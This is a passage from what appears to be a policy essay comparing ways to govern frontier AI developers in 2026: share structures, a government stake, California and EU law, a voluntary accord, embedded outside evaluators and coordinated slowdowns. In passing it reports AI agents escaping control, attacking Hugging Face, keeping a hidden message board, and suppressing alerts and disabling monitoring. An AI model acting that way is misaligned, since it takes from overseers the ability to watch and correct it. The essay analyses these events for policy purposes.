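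2. Some shares carry more votes than others. Founders might hold the most powerful class, and citizens of countries that accept a common AI safety framework might be allowed to buy a middle class.
3. The board meets more often than usual and has its own resources for oversight.
4. The US government sets safety rules. It can block a product, make the company vet its staff, or shut down development until the company meets a standard.
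5. The government promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Data centres in several countries make the promise costly to break.

If there is only one company, the government might also help it get ahead by restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better.

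He gives three reasons for the plan. First, property law is old and well tested, unlike an institution invented for superintelligence. Second, investors would defend a company they partly owned, and a rival state that shared in its profits and votes might feel less need to race against it. Third, the plan is close to what already exists, so governments could adopt it quickly.

Bostrom argues that it would be fairer than an American state project, too. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has an equal share to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, about 4.2% of the world's people, shared a project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be:

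1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

He estimates that world stock ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly lower but still very unequal. The comparison is reasonable for profits, but less so for control. In Bostrom's illustration, the three classes of shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If they made up 90%, 9% and 1% of the company's shares, the holders of the last 1% would have about 85% of the votes.

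Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 came close to carrying out several parts of the plan. Anyone with a suitable brokerage account can now own part of a frontier developer with a public purpose. But the founders' special share carries more votes than all the public's shares combined, so wide ownership did little to spread control. It might even make caution harder, because millions of people now lose money when the company delays a model.

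Spreading data centres across countries would also weaken security, for the same reason that the specialists in Harris and Harris opposed spreading them across several American states. Bostrom allows for this by proposing to spread them only as far as is practical for security, but the most secure version of his company would then be the easiest for the US government to seize.

Strong promises to investors could also make regulation harder. Philip Morris used an investment treaty to challenge Australia's plain packaging law for cigarettes. The company lost, but the government spent years defending the law. A treaty protecting foreign shareholders in an AI company would need to state clearly that a safety shutdown does not count as taking their property.

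Bostrom accepts that a rival such as China might build its own superintelligence even if it held shares in American companies, since the US could still refuse to sell it the best models. A foreign government could vote its shares, regulate sales at home or, as a last resort, seize data centres on its territory, but it could not order a training run in California to stop. Bostrom replies that people should compare his plan with realistic alternatives, and that foreigners would have even less influence over an American state project.

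### Five percent for the government

Altman suggested a more modest change in ownership, in which leading American developers would each give 5% of their shares to a government fund. He argued that this was the best way to share AI's profits with the public, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). It was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree. *Why does OpenAI want the US government to own a 5% stake* (Financial Express) describes the talks as early and conceptual, and compares the fund to Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend.

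OpenAI's contribution of about $43 billion would have come to roughly $125 per American. OpenAI would be giving its shares away, whereas the government paid $8.9 billion for its shares in Intel.

The stake would give the government little control over OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint all the directors. But it might give the fund a useful right to sue. Delaware lets shareholders who hold at least 2% of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for neglecting its public purpose, so a fund with 5% could sue by itself. The fund would have this right at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at Google or Meta, which are ordinary corporations.

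*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the problem of regulatory conflicts of interest. If a safety delay cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the fund holding the government's 5% stake would lose about $2.1 billion. An equal stake in every developer would give officials little reason to favour one company over another, but more reason to go easy on the whole industry.

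Officials can interrupt a company's business without owning shares in it. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models after the government used export controls to restrict their use by certain foreign nationals. Avcioglu reports that the government let Anthropic restore access once the company had dealt with officials' safety concerns. Export controls worked quickly in this case, but they govern who may use a technology and do not address whether it is safe to train.

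### Duties and promises

The table compares the main outside checks on frontier developers in December 2026. The first two are laws, and the others depend mainly on the companies' consent.

| Check | Who receives information | Who can order a stop | If the company refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's frontier AI law | The public, and the state's emergency office | Nobody under this law, though courts can act under others | Up to $1 million for each violation |
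| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission, for models on the EU market | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Outside auditors | The company | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's evaluator agreements | Four outside groups, and the public through their reports | OpenAI | Evaluators can publicise some refusals |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and protect employees who report serious dangers. They must also send the state summaries of the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

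The Act defines such incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, but the July attack on Hugging Face physically hurt nobody. The attack would also count if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but only if this showed a substantially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI could dispute whether either condition was met. A duty to report any unauthorised escape would have been easier to apply, and would have covered the agent that reached the internet in May.

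California is also using its business practices law against OpenAI. Its lawsuit, filed on 16 November, seeks up to $2,500 for each violation, better monitoring and secure test environments, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If a court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000, though it may count them differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more than the fine.

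The lawsuit also shows how a promise can have legal consequences. Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's public assurance that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI gave that assurance voluntarily, but California can sue if the assurance misled people. Companies may respond to such lawsuits by promising less.

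Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An audit can show that a company broke its own safety rules, which the company's own report might leave out. Audits are less useful if the rules are weak, and someone else still has to act on the findings. The requirement is also at least a year away, and if the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, that length will grow about eightfold in a year.

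The European Commission has the strongest powers in the table. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test the models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to examine a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. A developer with $40 billion in annual turnover could be fined $1.2 billion for refusing to comply.

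These powers depend on access to the European market. A company could keep a model out of Europe and still use it at home, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar gap, but it covers internal models in some cases where they might get around oversight. That exception could matter for a research model like the one behind most of the July attack.

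The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and that Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are sensible measures, and a legislature could turn them into law. Until then, the president would decide what, if anything, to do about a company that dismissed its auditor.

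### OpenAI's evaluators

The most concrete result of these promises so far came on 16 November, the day California sued. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups that will examine the company's models during training and internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work supports its commitments under the White House accord.

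- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for bad behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI also intends to have it test the monitors themselves.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
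- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training. It will also publish some of what it learns.

Giving outside evaluators access during training is an improvement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the problems behind the July attack, which arose much earlier. It calls for giving evaluators the same access as an employee.

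Altman pledged employee-level access on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but says the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. It points out that OpenAI can choose which of its staff Apollo speaks to and must approve the materials and researchers Transluce uses. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but its account of the restrictions largely matches what the evaluators have published.

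The limits on evaluators' conversations with employees may matter most. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before they discuss anything substantial, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, added that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

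If these terms had applied in May 2026, Apollo's researchers might have found the agents' message board in the monitoring records, provided OpenAI had given them the right ones. But an engineer who had seen the board and wanted to tell Apollo privately would first have had to tell OpenAI. After OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, she might well have kept quiet.

Apollo's right to describe its own limits is a useful protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It generally cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

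Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for evidence that managers ignored a warning. A public regulator that received both kinds of finding immediately could act while the details stayed secret, but the agreements are between the evaluators and the company they evaluate.

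### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI, he proposed outside evaluators inside each developer, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Musk posted "Dario is right". But Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model, ETV Bharat reported.

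Amodei's main worry was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models for the estimate. Control may also be getting harder. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's discovery that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. It also cites later OpenAI research that found more capable models harder to supervise.

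Employees were worried too. NDTV reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. In October, industry insiders and recently departed employees raised alarms at a New York City Council hearing, according to KSAT. Quitting a company that seems to be moving too fast does little if a competitor hires the researcher or carries on without her. Like their chief executives, staff who want the whole field to slow down can't achieve that by acting alone.

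A simple model shows why a company might want a joint slowdown but refuse to slow down alone. Suppose a long pause would prevent a disaster only if every leading developer joined. Let *b* be the value a company puts on preventing the disaster, *c* the cost of pausing, and *d* the extra loss if its rivals continue. If *q* is the probability that they all pause, joining them is worthwhile when:

*qb* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*d*

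With invented values of *b* = 10, *c* = 2 and *d* = 6, the company should pause only if it thinks the probability *q* that the others will pause is above 50%. A reliable agreement could raise *q* enough to change its decision. But a company that thinks the danger is imaginary sets *b* at zero and never joins voluntarily, so it needs a penalty for staying out.

Amodei and Altman therefore concede much of Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument about rivalry when they call for coordination. They lead two of the most powerful AI companies in the world, and both asked for help to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work on their own in 2026, but only for limited periods and after specific failures. Anthropic committed on its own to only one of Amodei's three steps, the evaluators, who can report a danger but cannot stop the company.

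AI companies' calls for a slowdown may also be self-serving. A slowdown that applied to everyone would help today's leaders keep their position, and companies give up little by calling for one if it never happens. Even sincere companies can't easily arrange a slowdown privately, because competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law. These are reasons for a government to write the rule rather than ignore the request. The rule could set a test that triggers a pause, let outside evaluators check that everyone is complying, and fine any company that continued.

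The table compares the options, assuming that each works roughly as its supporters intend. "Security" means protection against the theft of models and research secrets.

| Option | Security | Accountability | Speed of response | Concentration of power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required safety committee | Little direct effect | Directors learn more but still answer to the company | Fast if staff can report directly, but no power to stop | Stays with the company |
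| Aligned structuring | Little direct effect | Depends on a few trustees or charity directors | Fast if they hold a veto | Shifts from investors to unelected outsiders |
| Open global investment | Worse if data centres are spread abroad | To shareholders and the host government | As fast as the host's regulators | Spreads profits more than votes; one company could become a monopoly |
| 5% government stake | No direct effect | Weaker if owning shares makes officials lenient | No direct effect | Gives the state slightly more influence |
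| State audits and reporting | Audits can expose weaknesses | Strong, but mostly after the event | Days to years | Several companies remain |
| European Commission's powers | Can demand better protection | To a public authority that can impose fines | Probably weeks or months | Gives Europe a check on American companies |
| White House accord | Depends on the auditors | Weak, with no legal penalty | Depends on the company | Stays with companies and the president |
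| Embedded evaluators | A small added risk from more people with access | Public reports, within agreed limits | Can notice problems early but cannot stop them | Stays with the company |
| Coordinated slowing | More time to improve it | Strong only if outsiders can verify it | Fast if the triggers are set in advance | May protect today's leaders from new competitors |
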